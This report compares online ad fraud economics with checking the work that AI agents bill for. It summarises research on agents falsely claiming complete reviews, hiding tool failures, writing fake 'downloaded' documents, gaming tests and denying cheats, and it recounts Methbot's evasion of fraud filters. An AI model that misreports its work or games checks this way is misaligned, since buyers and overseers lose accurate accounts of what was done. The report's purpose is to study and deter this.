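# What ad fraud economics teaches about verifying work claimed by AI agents

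## How buyers came to pay for events they cannot see

Online advertisers pay for events they cannot see, such as an ad appearing on a stranger's phone, a click, or an app installation. They learn of these events from a count, and the companies that supply the count usually earn more when it is higher. Advertisers have bought this way for about thirty years, and ad fraud, the faking of such events for money, developed along with the market. Companies that buy work from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have begun to pay on similar terms. The seller bills them for the number of support conversations resolved or tasks completed, based largely on its own records.

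### Who is who in online advertising

The advertiser is the company with something to sell. It often hires an agency to plan its campaigns and buy ad space. Publishers, which include any website or app that shows ads, own the space. An ad network gathers space from many publishers and resells it, so advertisers and publishers never need to deal with each other. Measurement firms count the ads and try to exclude whatever should not be counted.

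Real chains are longer. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2019) lists ten kinds of party that may help deliver a single display ad, and each intermediary takes a cut. The paper cites a 2017 study by the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, which found that 58 cents of each dollar spent through automated ad buying reached a publisher and fees took the other 42.

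Almost everyone in such a chain benefits from a higher count, including some of the people hired to look after the advertiser. Gordon and colleagues note that many marketers ask their agencies to evaluate their own performance. Before the internet, newspapers and other media inflated their circulation figures to raise ad prices, and the print trade partly fixed this by using an outside auditor, the Audit Bureau of Circulation.

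### From impressions to clicks to sales

An impression is one showing of an ad. Under "cost per mille" pricing (mille is Latin for thousand), the network counts impressions and the advertiser pays for each thousand. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives prices of one to four euros per thousand, so a single impression costs a fraction of a cent, too little for anyone to investigate. Publishers could hide ads in a frame one pixel wide or underneath other ads, and automated programs (bots) could load pages that no person visited.

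Advertisers pushed for payment per click instead and got it. A click seemed to show that somebody had at least noticed the ad. Dishonest publishers then faked clicks, some with rooms full of low-paid workers and others with networks of hijacked computers (botnets).

The next step was to pay only for a conversion, an action the advertiser values, such as an app install or a purchase. The purest form of this is affiliate marketing. An affiliate is a website that links to a merchant's shop and earns a commission, perhaps $5 or 10% of the price, only when a visitor follows the link and buys. In *Affiliate Marketing Abuses*, a talk to people who manage such programmes, Edelman (2012) listed invisible banner ads, click-fraud rooms and click-fraud botnets as problems that affiliate marketing fixes, before turning to its own abuses. Edelman and Brandi (2014), in *Risk, Information, and Incentives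 in Online Affiliate Marketing*, recount that The Economist had called it "the holy grail of online advertising" and that one large affiliate network sold it to merchants as "low risk". It seemed that a merchant could not lose by paying only for sales that really happened.

eBay found out. Shawn Hogan ran an ad network whose code, according to the indictment, made visitors' browsers silently request eBay's home page. That request planted a cookie, a small file by which eBay recognised who had referred a customer. If the visitor later bought something on eBay, Hogan collected a commission on a purchase that the visitor would have made anyway. eBay paid Hogan more than $15 million in 2006 and 2007. Hogan was its highest-paid affiliate; the second-largest, Brian Dunning, faced similar charges, and both pleaded guilty. These sales were genuine and only the credit for them was false.

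In another case that Edelman and Brandi describe, two brothers noticed that the retailer Nordstrom paid commission on orders it later cancelled. They placed 4,000 orders, worth about $23.7 million, that they knew Nordstrom would cancel. Nordstrom paid roughly $2 million in commission to a rebate site, which passed about $1.1 million of it to the brothers.

Each new unit tied payment more closely to what the advertiser wanted, but each could be faked in its own way. Whether the changes reduced the damage overall is harder to establish, but one pair of figures suggests they did not reduce it much. A 2015 estimate from the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, put the yearly US cost of invalid traffic (roughly, activity that should not count for payment) at $4.6 billion. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) reports that 70% of that cost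 fell on ads priced per click or per action and 30% on ads priced per impression. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* cites another of the bureau's reports, which put clicks and conversions at around two thirds of all online advertising income. The supposedly safer units therefore accounted for about the same share of the losses as of the income. This comparison is rough, since the figures come from separate reports and nobody can count undetected fakes, but it does not support the idea that paying for results makes checking unnecessary.

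### Why the standards body avoids the word fraud

The Media Rating Council is the US industry body that writes the rules for measuring audiences and accredits measurement firms after yearly audits. Its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) defines invalid traffic as activity that fails certain quality or completeness criteria, or that otherwise is not legitimate traffic that should be counted. The examples include falsified impressions and clicks, forced installs of mobile apps, and false credit for a conversion, so they cover every payment unit described above.

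The definition of invalid traffic does not depend on intent. The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) describes fraud as "a legal term that implies intent that cannot always be discerned". Much invalid traffic is not meant to deceive anyone. A program that archives web pages, for example, loads the ads on those pages, and the advertiser should not pay for those impressions. A measurement firm only has to decide whether an event belongs in the count, so it can remove the event without proving intent. Anyone who checks the work of AI agents will also want to be able to reject claimed work without proving an intent to deceive.

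### How vendors sell agent work

In this report, an AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in several steps. It reads a request, decides what to do, calls other software (such as an order database or a refund system), reads the results, and continues until it finishes or hands over to a person. The vendor is the company that sells the agent's work and bills for it, and the buyer is the company that pays. A billable event is anything that triggers a payment under their contract.

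Vendors of AI agents currently charge for several kinds of events. Salesforce (2025) introduced a price of $0.10 per action, which is one small step such as updating a customer record. Its price list, *Agentforce Pricing*, also includes prices of $2 per conversation and $2 per resolution by its Help Agent. Since April 2026, HubSpot has charged $0.50 for each conversation its support agent resolves and $1 for each sales lead its prospecting agent recommends. Intercom charges $0.99 for each "outcome" of its support agent, Fin. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) announced that an outcome can now include a case that Fin prepares and then hands to a human because the buyer has configured it to do so.

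OpenAI has gone furthest towards charging for a whole task. In August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that some major customers could choose to pay only when OpenAI's AI completes a task, such as handling a support interaction. OpenAI had not announced the scheme, and *OpenAI cambia las reglas* (Luis A., 2026) noted at the time that neither the prices nor the criteria for a successful task were public.

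Advertisers moved fairly steadily from paying per impression towards paying per sale. Agent pricing has changed less steadily. Salesforce first charged a flat price per conversation, drew criticism for it, then added a price per action and later a price per resolution. The trade site Salesforce Ben reads this sequence as something of an experiment. Mixed pricing is also common. The newsletter Growth Unhinged (2026) surveyed more than 230 software companies that spring and found that 37% combined two or more pricing models and 29% let customers choose between several.

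Published figures on outcome pricing, the practice of charging per result instead of per user or per unit of computing, seem to conflict because they count different things. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), a survey of over 300 executives at companies building AI products, found that 23% of the companies used outcome pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. The companies blend 1.7 pricing models on average, so many of the 23% presumably charge in other ways as well. The consulting firm AlixPartners found that only 4 of 65 major software companies had moved to outcome pricing entirely, all of them in customer service. In 53 of the 65, the customer still bore the risk that the software would not perform.

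The consultancy Bain did a third count, of the meters that software companies use to charge for AI. It classed about 10% as charging for outcomes, 55% for outputs and 35% for effort, such as computing used. An output is a finished piece of work, which the buyer pays for whether or not it helps them. Bain gives a recommended lead as an example of an output, but HubSpot sells recommended leads under what it calls outcome-based pricing, so part of the disagreement between surveys is about what counts as an outcome.

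In a survey reported by Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Are Outcome-Based and Hybrid AI Pricing Models Rewriting the Vendor Playbook?*, 27% of enterprise software buyers favoured outcome pricing and 43% preferred to pay for consumption. Outcome pricing proper remains a minority practice, well established only in customer support. The need to verify is wider, because buyers who pay per action or per recommended lead also rely on a count that somebody else keeps. Outputs and outcomes together make up about 65% of Bain's meters.

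### What the two markets share

A claim, as used here, is a report by an agent or its vendor that the agent has done a piece of work, where payment depends on that report. Claims have the same economic structure as reported ad impressions and clicks.

Buyers do not see the events they pay for. A support conversation, for example, takes place between the vendor's software and the buyer's customer, alongside thousands of others. The buyer could read every transcript, but that would take much of the labour it meant to save. Smaller units are even harder to see. Yaron Schneider argues in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Per-Action Pricing Is Especially Bad for AI Agents* that the software framework around an agent generates the retries, callbacks and tool calls, so the person paying may have little way to predict how many billable actions a run will trigger. A buyer who cannot roughly estimate that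 number will not notice when it is too high.

The party that reports the event also gains from a higher count. Intercom says charging per resolution aligned its incentives with its customers', because its revenue depended directly on how well Fin performed. This is true to the extent that the count is accurate, because the revenue depended on how many conversations were recorded as resolved. A vendor can raise that number by resolving more conversations or by recording more of them as resolved.

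The second method costs almost nothing. Intercom at first charged $0.99 per resolution while expecting each one to cost it $1.21, according to *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), so it stood to lose 22 cents on every genuine success. (Its margins later improved a great deal.) An invented resolution would have brought in the same 99 cents for the cost of adding a line to a database, and marking a failed conversation as resolved would have added no cost. Nothing suggests that Intercom did either. But for a while, honest work was less profitable than false claims would have been, and the same will hold for any vendor whose agents are expensive to run.

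### Where agent work differs

Most agent work leaves something behind, whereas an ad impression is over in a second and survives only as log entries, many of them held by companies with a stake in the count. An agent that issues a refund changes a balance in a payment system, and one that fixes a bug changes a file. Intercom says its agent Fin reads from and writes to external systems in cases such as subscription changes and billing disputes. The buyer often holds the changed record and can look it up, which is an advantage over the advertiser's position. But an agent that only answers a question leaves a transcript, which does not show whether the answer helped. Even a changed record proves only that the agent produced an output; the customer who got the refund may still be waiting for a replacement.

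Buyers of agent work also have a more direct relationship with the seller. An affiliate merchant typically buys from thousands of small partners it has never met, some with no assets to recover. A buyer of agent work signs a contract with a named vendor that hopes for a renewal, and the buyer can bargain for access to logs or for refunds. The vendor still has its own suppliers. Companies in ICONIQ's survey run an average of about 3.3 AI models each, and models licensed from other firms are the most common type, so the vendor may have to answer for the behaviour of a model it did not build.

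That matters because the agent itself can misreport. This last difference has no close precedent in advertising. A language model may state that it completed a step it skipped, without anyone at the vendor planning or even noticing it. The closest case is the web archiver that inflates an impression count by accident, but the archiver makes no statement about its work, while an agent's statement may go straight into the bill.

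### Three kinds of false claim

A claim is false if it does not meet the contract's definition of the billable event, regardless of intent. This definition follows the Media Rating Council, which also disregards motive. That is the right rule for deciding what to pay, but the origin of an error matters a good deal when deciding how to look for it.

Deliberate fabrication by a vendor is the closest parallel to click fraud. The vendor bills for work that did not happen, for instance by adding conversations that no customer had. Its records will match the bill because it wrote both. Only evidence from another source, such as the buyer's payment system or the customers themselves, can expose the fabrication.

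Overclaiming is an agent's reporting of work that its own record shows it did not do. For example, a support agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, but its log contains no calls to the refund system. The vendor may unknowingly pass the claim on to billing. Anyone who compares the claim with an accurate log can find the error.

When a contract defines success loosely, an honest vendor with a working agent can still bill for results that are worth nothing to the buyer. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* imagines a furniture retailer that pays $2 for each resolved issue, where an issue counts as resolved after 72 hours of silence and an automated check. A shopper who gives up and buys from a competitor also falls silent, so the retailer pays $2 even though it lost the sale. The vendor's claim is false if it has stretched the contract's definition. But if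 the contract does treat silence as success, the claim is true, and inspecting the logs won't recover the money. Buyers should expect to meet this problem first, because it only requires a vendor to interpret its own contract in its own favour.

When a vendor's agent overclaims, the first invoice is an honest mistake, but the vendor is fabricating if it later finds the error and keeps billing.

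## How often AI agents report work they did not do

Researchers can measure how often agents overclaim by comparing the agents' reports with their logs. In a 2026 test of twelve models, 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. In a sample of real programming work, 37% of reports contained at least one statement that the log contradicted or did not support. These rates vary a lot with the model and the task, and neither measures how often invoices are false.

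### Comparing the report with the log

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents the tedious job of reading a large set of files and writing a one-page brief about them. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios. In the three that involve computer code, the agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), reviews the configuration of an infrastructure system (100 files), or decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). In the other two, it vets 240 files of mathematical proofs or plans a software team's next round of work from 519 documents.

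The agents could have read everything, since even the largest scenario would have filled only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the commercial models. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and included a request to explain how they had scoped the review, so an agent that had skipped files had an obvious place to say so.

To find out what an agent had read, the researchers identified the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. A file counted as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools. This standard is generous, since a search that returned just one of those lines was enough. Another AI model then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review.

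Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code scenarios. That made 1,140 runs in total. The agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of these runs, and 80.4% of the incomplete runs produced misleading reports. Most of the misleading reports falsely claimed a complete review, and the others did not mention the untouched files.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
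|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% |
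| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Every model gave misleading reports in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The models differ in how they mislead. Grok-4.6 rarely stated anything false about its coverage, but more than half of its reports didn't mention the gap in coverage. It would rank best of the twelve models if a check looked only for false statements, but in the bottom half if the check also counted omissions.

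The researchers also planted between one and four defects in each scenario, such as a fraud alarm that no longer triggered any response. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was partial. Touching every file did not guarantee a careful review, since 17.8% of the runs that did so read less than half of the lines.

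Some agents can divide a job among subagents, which are additional model sessions that each handle part of it. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the rest. With subagents, the agents touched 97.3% of files on average, up from 86.9%, and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. However, 93.8% of the incomplete reviews with subagents were misleading, compared with 80.7% of those without.

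The paper concludes that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. A buyer may care more about the total number of misleading reports, which by these figures was 276 in 600 runs without subagents and 183 with them. Requiring subagents therefore made misleading reports rarer, but it also made a report less likely to mention a gap when the review had one.

### Reports from real programming work

OverclaimBench is an artificial test. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between software developers and coding agents. They sampled 500 sessions, took at most one report from each and checked 435 reports against the logs. They counted a claim about the agent's work as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log supported. Of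 the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

To see what agents get wrong, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims that came from cases where a user had objected and the agent had then conceded the point. They sorted the claims into four categories:

- Overstated success (69.3%), such as announcing that a job is complete when a required part is missing.
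- Misreported observations (13.3%), such as a wrong count or a test result that the log does not show.
- Faulty technical explanations (12.4%), such as presenting a guess about the cause of a fault as established.
- Misattributed evidence (8.3%), such as reporting that a new version of a program is running well on the strength of a health check of the old one.

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. They may differ from the shares across all reports, since this set contains only errors that a user noticed.

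In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update an existing pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded to the project's main repository, while the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy. The developer questioned the report because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried a different branch name, which changed nothing, then found the right copy and uploaded the work there. The original log recorded real work and test results, so someone who checked only that the agent had been busy and its tests had passed would have approved the report.

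Sorting out a disputed report took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at 3 turns and 5.6 minutes, because some cases took much longer than others. The recorded minutes exclude the time between an agent's reply and the user's next message, so they miss much of the time users spent reading and checking. A buyer who pays by usage would also pay for the agent's extra work. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample of messages from other sessions.

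Users probably miss many such errors. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) found 6,623 descriptions of an agent mishandling a delegated task in a search of 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. In 10.3% of these descriptions, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported changing it.

The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it does not show how often agents misreport. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users. The number who had encountered each type of failure was almost unrelated to how often that type appeared on Reddit. Participants tended to rate a type of failure as more serious if they thought it was harder to notice, and misreported actions were among the types they considered both serious and hard to notice.

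### Tasks that cannot be done

Unlike the tasks in OverclaimBench, the 200 tasks in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) could not be completed as requested, because a tool was broken or a file was missing. Guo, Liu and colleagues gave these tasks to 11 models and checked whether the agents reported the problem.

AI agents often report work they did not do. When the tool for reading a file was broken, agents gave an answer without reporting the failure in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the file opened but lacked the necessary information, they did the same in 76% of cases on average. In another set of tasks, the requested file was unreadable but a file with a similar name was next to it. Agents used the substitute without saying so in 54% of these cases.

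In the remaining tasks, the agent had to download a document, usually as the first step of a longer job. When the agent had no download tool, it failed to report this in 72% of cases, and in 22% it wrote a fake document itself and saved it as if it had downloaded it. When the document did not exist, the figures were 61% and 45%. An agent counted as honest if its reply or the file contained any hint that the content was synthetic, so the fakes in these figures gave the user no warning.

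These fake files show that checking what an agent changed is not always enough. Some of them were whole medical records or policy reports, and all of them would have passed a check that a file with the right name exists. The check has to include something the agent could not have written, such as the original document or the download log.

Guo and colleagues also tested what affects this behaviour in three of the models. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Removing that requirement cut the rate of unreported failures from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling agents not to guess and to report any problem also helped, but 25–50% of cases remained deceptive. A billing system is likely to require a fixed-format answer too, such as a status for each task. The study did not test a format with a "could not complete" option, but its results suggest that adding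 one would be a simple precaution.

### Passing the check without doing the job

An agent can also pass the test used to judge its work without doing what the test is meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. It differs from overclaiming because the agent's report that the tests passed or the number went up may be accurate but incomplete.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives more rates from the same test, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9%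 for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The choice of model can therefore change the risk of cheating by a factor of more than 70, and the buyer of an agent's work may not know which model the vendor uses. But a low score here does not mean that a model's reports are reliable. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The test counts this as cheating, even though the agent would have been telling the truth if it had reported that it freed the space. OverclaimBench measures something else and tested earlier models, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

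None of these agents worked for pay, but one set of experiments resembled payment on acceptance. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing any work by others, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, so rejecting cheats offered little protection.

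The behaviour also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. If a vendor's agents share a record of past work, false claims may come in clusters. A buyer who finds a false claim should ask which other agents had access to it.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is also a weak check. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

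### How training could produce false reports

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an agent has read 60 of 100 files. It can report that it read 60, or that it read all 100. A grader that checks only the final report may well score the false one higher, and training then makes false reports more common. The problem stays hidden on easy tasks, because an agent that always finishes can truthfully say so. Longer tasks take more work to finish, but claiming to have finished them takes no extra work.

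Smyth and colleagues suggest two versions of this explanation. In the first, the agent sometimes leaves work unfinished during training, but the grader cannot tell it from finished work, so the agent learns to satisfy the grader. In the second, the training tasks are so easy that the agent always finishes them. Training then cannot distinguish an agent that aims to finish from one that aims to say it has finished, and the difference appears only on harder work. Graders need to inspect the log if the first version is right, and training needs to include long or impossible tasks if the second is.

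Some evidence supports the first version. According to OpenAI, as cited by Smyth and colleagues, its o3 model made false statements about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5, which had specific training against deception, never concealed that an online document did not exist, but it concealed a broken file reader in 62.5% of cases. On OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews were misleading. Training against one kind of false report does not seem to remove the others.

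Other causes may contribute. Guo and colleagues note that a tool failure usually reaches the agent as a short line of text with no penalty, so the agent may treat it as a minor glitch and carry on. Some false reports look more like careless reading. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model one faulty proof to check, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly without flagging the change, then certified that it had checked the argument line by line. Neither paper tested whether training causes overclaiming, so that explanation is plausible but unproven.

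If this is right, an agent in training can earn a high score by claiming work it did not do, much as eBay's dishonest affiliates earned commissions by planting cookies without referring anyone. A vendor that tuned its agent to maximise recorded resolutions would recreate this incentive, with the buyer's money at stake. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit post about a customer support agent that was measured on how quickly it resolved tickets. According to the post, the agent learned to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. This is one unverified anecdote, but many vendors now bill for each ticket marked as resolved.

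### What carries over to paid work

None of these studies compares a vendor's invoices with the work behind them, so they show how readily agents produce false reports but not how many of those reports buyers pay for. A careful vendor might catch many false reports before billing, while one that tunes its agent on billed results might produce more of them. The evidence on ad fraud has roughly the opposite weakness. Court cases such as the one against eBay's affiliates establish that payments were made, but nobody knows how many similar schemes went unnoticed.

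The tasks also differ from most agent work that companies now buy by result, such as support conversations, which are typically much shorter. Smyth and colleagues made their scenarios demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying their rates to all agent tasks. The results should transfer better to document review, compliance checks and security audits, where the buyer pays for thoroughness and a clean result looks the same whether or not the agent read everything. The 37% from Yang and colleagues comes from ordinary work, but all of it is programming on public projects by developers who had agreed to share their logs.

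A report can be misleading about something the contract does not pay for, so even an accurate count of misleading reports would not give the number of false claims for payment. One agent in the coding study reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10. It had created the four new items it was supposed to create, so a bill for those four would have been correct.

The 1,140 runs of OverclaimBench show how much the definition of billable work matters. If a buyer pays for each brief delivered, the vendor earns a fee for practically every run. Suppose instead that the buyer pays only for reviews that cover every file, and the vendor bills for every run in which the agent does not admit a gap. The vendor then bills for 988 reviews, of which 622 (63%) are false claims. It earns nothing for the 152 runs in which the agent admitted a gap, so unless someone checks the logs, the vendor earns more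 if its agent does not admit gaps.

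## Working out whether a false report pays

A buyer can keep a vendor from profiting from unreported gaps by checking only some of the logs. Before signing a contract, the buyer can calculate how much checking is enough from the price of the work, the cost of faking it, the chance of getting caught and the penalty.

### The deterrence condition

Let v be the price of one billable event and c the vendor's cost of making a false claim. The detection probability, q, is the chance that someone catches a given false claim. If someone does, the vendor loses the payment plus F, which covers all its other losses, such as a penalty in the contract or the profit from a customer who leaves.

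Suppose a vendor adds one false claim to its bill. It spends c in any case. With probability 1 − q nobody notices and it keeps v. With probability q it gets no payment and loses F as well. Its expected profit is

(1 − q)v − qF − c = v − c − q(v + F)

The extra claim stops being profitable once q(v + F) is at least as large as v − c, which means

q ≥ (v − c)/(v + F)

This example uses Intercom's price of $0.99 per outcome and assumes that a false claim costs one cent to produce. If a vendor that gets caught only has to return the money, F is zero and q must be at least 0.98/0.99, or about 99%, so the buyer would have to check practically everything. With a penalty of ten times the price on top of the refund, F is $9.90 and q only has to be at least 0.98/10.89, or about 9%.

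Often the vendor cannot add claims at will, because the buyer supplies the cases. It can still skip the work and claim to have done it. If the real work costs k, an honest vendor earns v − k. Faking is no better than working when v − c − q(v + F) is at most v − k, which gives

q ≥ (k − c)/(v + F)

At k = $0.50, the minimum is about 49% with no penalty and 4.5% with the tenfold one.

| Penalty beyond the refund | Minimum q to deter an extra false claim | Minimum q to deter faking instead of working |
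|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 49% |
| Equal to the price | 49% | 25% |
| 3 times the price | 25% | 12% |
| 10 times the price | 9% | 4.5% |
| 50 times the price | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The right-hand column is only safe to use if the vendor makes its choice before starting and can count on the work succeeding. Once an agent has tried and failed to resolve a conversation, the vendor has already spent the 50 cents and can only choose whether to claim a resolution, so the middle column applies. Every support agent fails on some conversations, so a buyer should normally plan for the higher figure.

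Faking is harder to deter when the work is expensive. When each resolution cost Intercom $1.21, the formula for faking instead of working gives a minimum detection probability of 121% without a penalty, so no amount of checking alone could have made honest resolutions the more profitable choice. A tenfold penalty would have lowered the minimum to 11%.

### Crime, punishment and costly checking

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders who are indifferent to risk care only about the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Since catching people is expensive and raising a fine is cheap, the cheapest policy against such offenders is to check very rarely and impose very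 large fines.

Becker doubted that real offenders are like this. Judges commonly held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and the studies of seven serious crimes that Becker cites mostly agreed. In his model, this means that offenders like taking risks.

A company cannot lose more than it owns. A start-up with $1 million in assets that has filed two million false claims can lose at most 50 cents on each beyond the refund, whatever penalty its contract sets. The minimum q for an extra claim is then 66%. Very large penalties would also deter honest vendors, because checkers will sometimes reject true claims.

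*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies contracts in which one party knows what happened and the other can find out only by paying for a check. In the basic version, the contract fixes in advance which reports lead to a check. All unchecked reports must then lead to the same payment, because otherwise the informed party would always send whichever one suited it best. In insurance, for example, a policyholder who reports no loss receives nothing and faces no check, while one who files a claim has to prove the damage.

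A fee per resolved conversation breaks this rule if nobody checks, because the vendor's report determines whether the vendor gets $0.99 or nothing. Townsend also showed that random checks can serve the two parties better than the best fixed rule. A buyer who audits at random can reach a detection probability of 9% without inspecting every claim.

A bonus for passing a check can partly replace a penalty. If checks reliably tell true claims from false ones and the buyer pays an extra $0.99 for each checked claim that passes, the minimum q for deterring a vendor from faking instead of working falls from 49% to 25%, even without a penalty. But the buyer then pays about 25 cents more, on average, for each honest claim, and the bonus doesn't deter extra claims, because a vendor gets no bonus for not making one.

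### What Methbot earned and what it cost its operator

Court records rarely contain enough to estimate these quantities for a real fraud, though Methbot is a partial exception. From September 2014 to December 2016, Aleksandr Zhukov ran an ad network called Media Methane, which other networks paid to place ads on publishers' websites. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud* describes how he instead rented more than 2,000 servers in data centres in Texas and the Netherlands and used them to load the ads, mostly videos, on blank pages falsely labelled as belonging to more than 6,000 publishers, including The New York Times.

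The servers had to look like human users. Zhukov leased more than 765,000 IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet, and falsely registered them as home connections. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) alleges that the group worked for about a year on simulating mouse movements. One member reminded the others that each video had to play for 60 to 90 seconds, because advertisers often refused to pay for shorter views.

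Zhukov also studied the detection software the fakes had to get past. In August 2015 he planned to examine the filters of several US security firms, and in October 2016, after finding that one firm's filter did not flag the traffic, he called the scheme "magnificent". In effect, he was measuring q before expanding. By December he was offering a potential partner 20 to 50 million views a day that could pass the filters.

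On one day in October 2016, the group's control panel recorded over $56,000 in revenue from more than 16 million fake views, or about a third of a cent per view. Over the whole scheme, the victims paid more than $7 million, and Zhukov kept more than $4.8 million of it. The scheme ended in December 2016, the same month the detection company White Ops published a report on it. Police arrested Zhukov in Bulgaria in 2018, and a jury convicted him in 2021. The judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3,827,493.

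The forfeiture was only about 80% of what Zhukov had pocketed, so any deterrence had to come from prison, and he was sentenced almost five years after the fraud ended. The case also bears on Becker's comparison with other work. Dzmitry Naskavets, who attended the trial and provides legal services to Russian speakers accused of similar crimes, says in The Record's *Self-described “king of fraud” is convicted for role in Methbot scam* (2021) that people with such experience could earn more in other work than with bots. If that is right, Methbot was a poor choice even before counting the prison term.

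Exposing Methbot did not stop a related scheme. According to the indictment, Sergey Ovsyannikov bought fake traffic from Methbot and gave the group technical advice. In December 2015 he and two others started a second fraud, known as 3ve, which used hijacked computers instead of rented servers. It ran until October 2018, almost two years after White Ops published its report on Methbot. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* reports that 3ve used over 1.7 million infected computers and that businesses paid over $29 million. The department later recovered $15.1 million from Swiss accounts. Ovsyannikov and one partner pleaded guilty, while the third remained at large.

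### When a platform gains from click fraud

Fake views and clicks pass through companies that take a fee on each one. In *Click Fraud*, Wilbur and Zhu (2009) asked whether such a company benefits from stopping them. They modeled a search engine that also places ads on other websites and pays those websites for clicks. The websites' owners can click the ads themselves, and each owner keeps doing so until the cost of the next fake click, including the growing risk of getting caught, equals what the click pays.

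Two advertisers compete for one ad slot. The higher bidder wins it and pays the lower bid for each click, up to a limit on clicks that the winner chooses. Suppose the slot brings 100 real clicks and is worth $80 to the lower bidder, who therefore bids 80 cents per click. The winner pays $80. Now suppose websites add 25 fake clicks and both advertisers know it. The lower bidder spreads the $80 over 125 clicks and bids 64 cents, so the winner still pays $80. The bids have fallen by a fifth, which is the share of clicks that are fake. The search engine's revenue is unchanged, although it may have to pass more of that revenue on to the websites.

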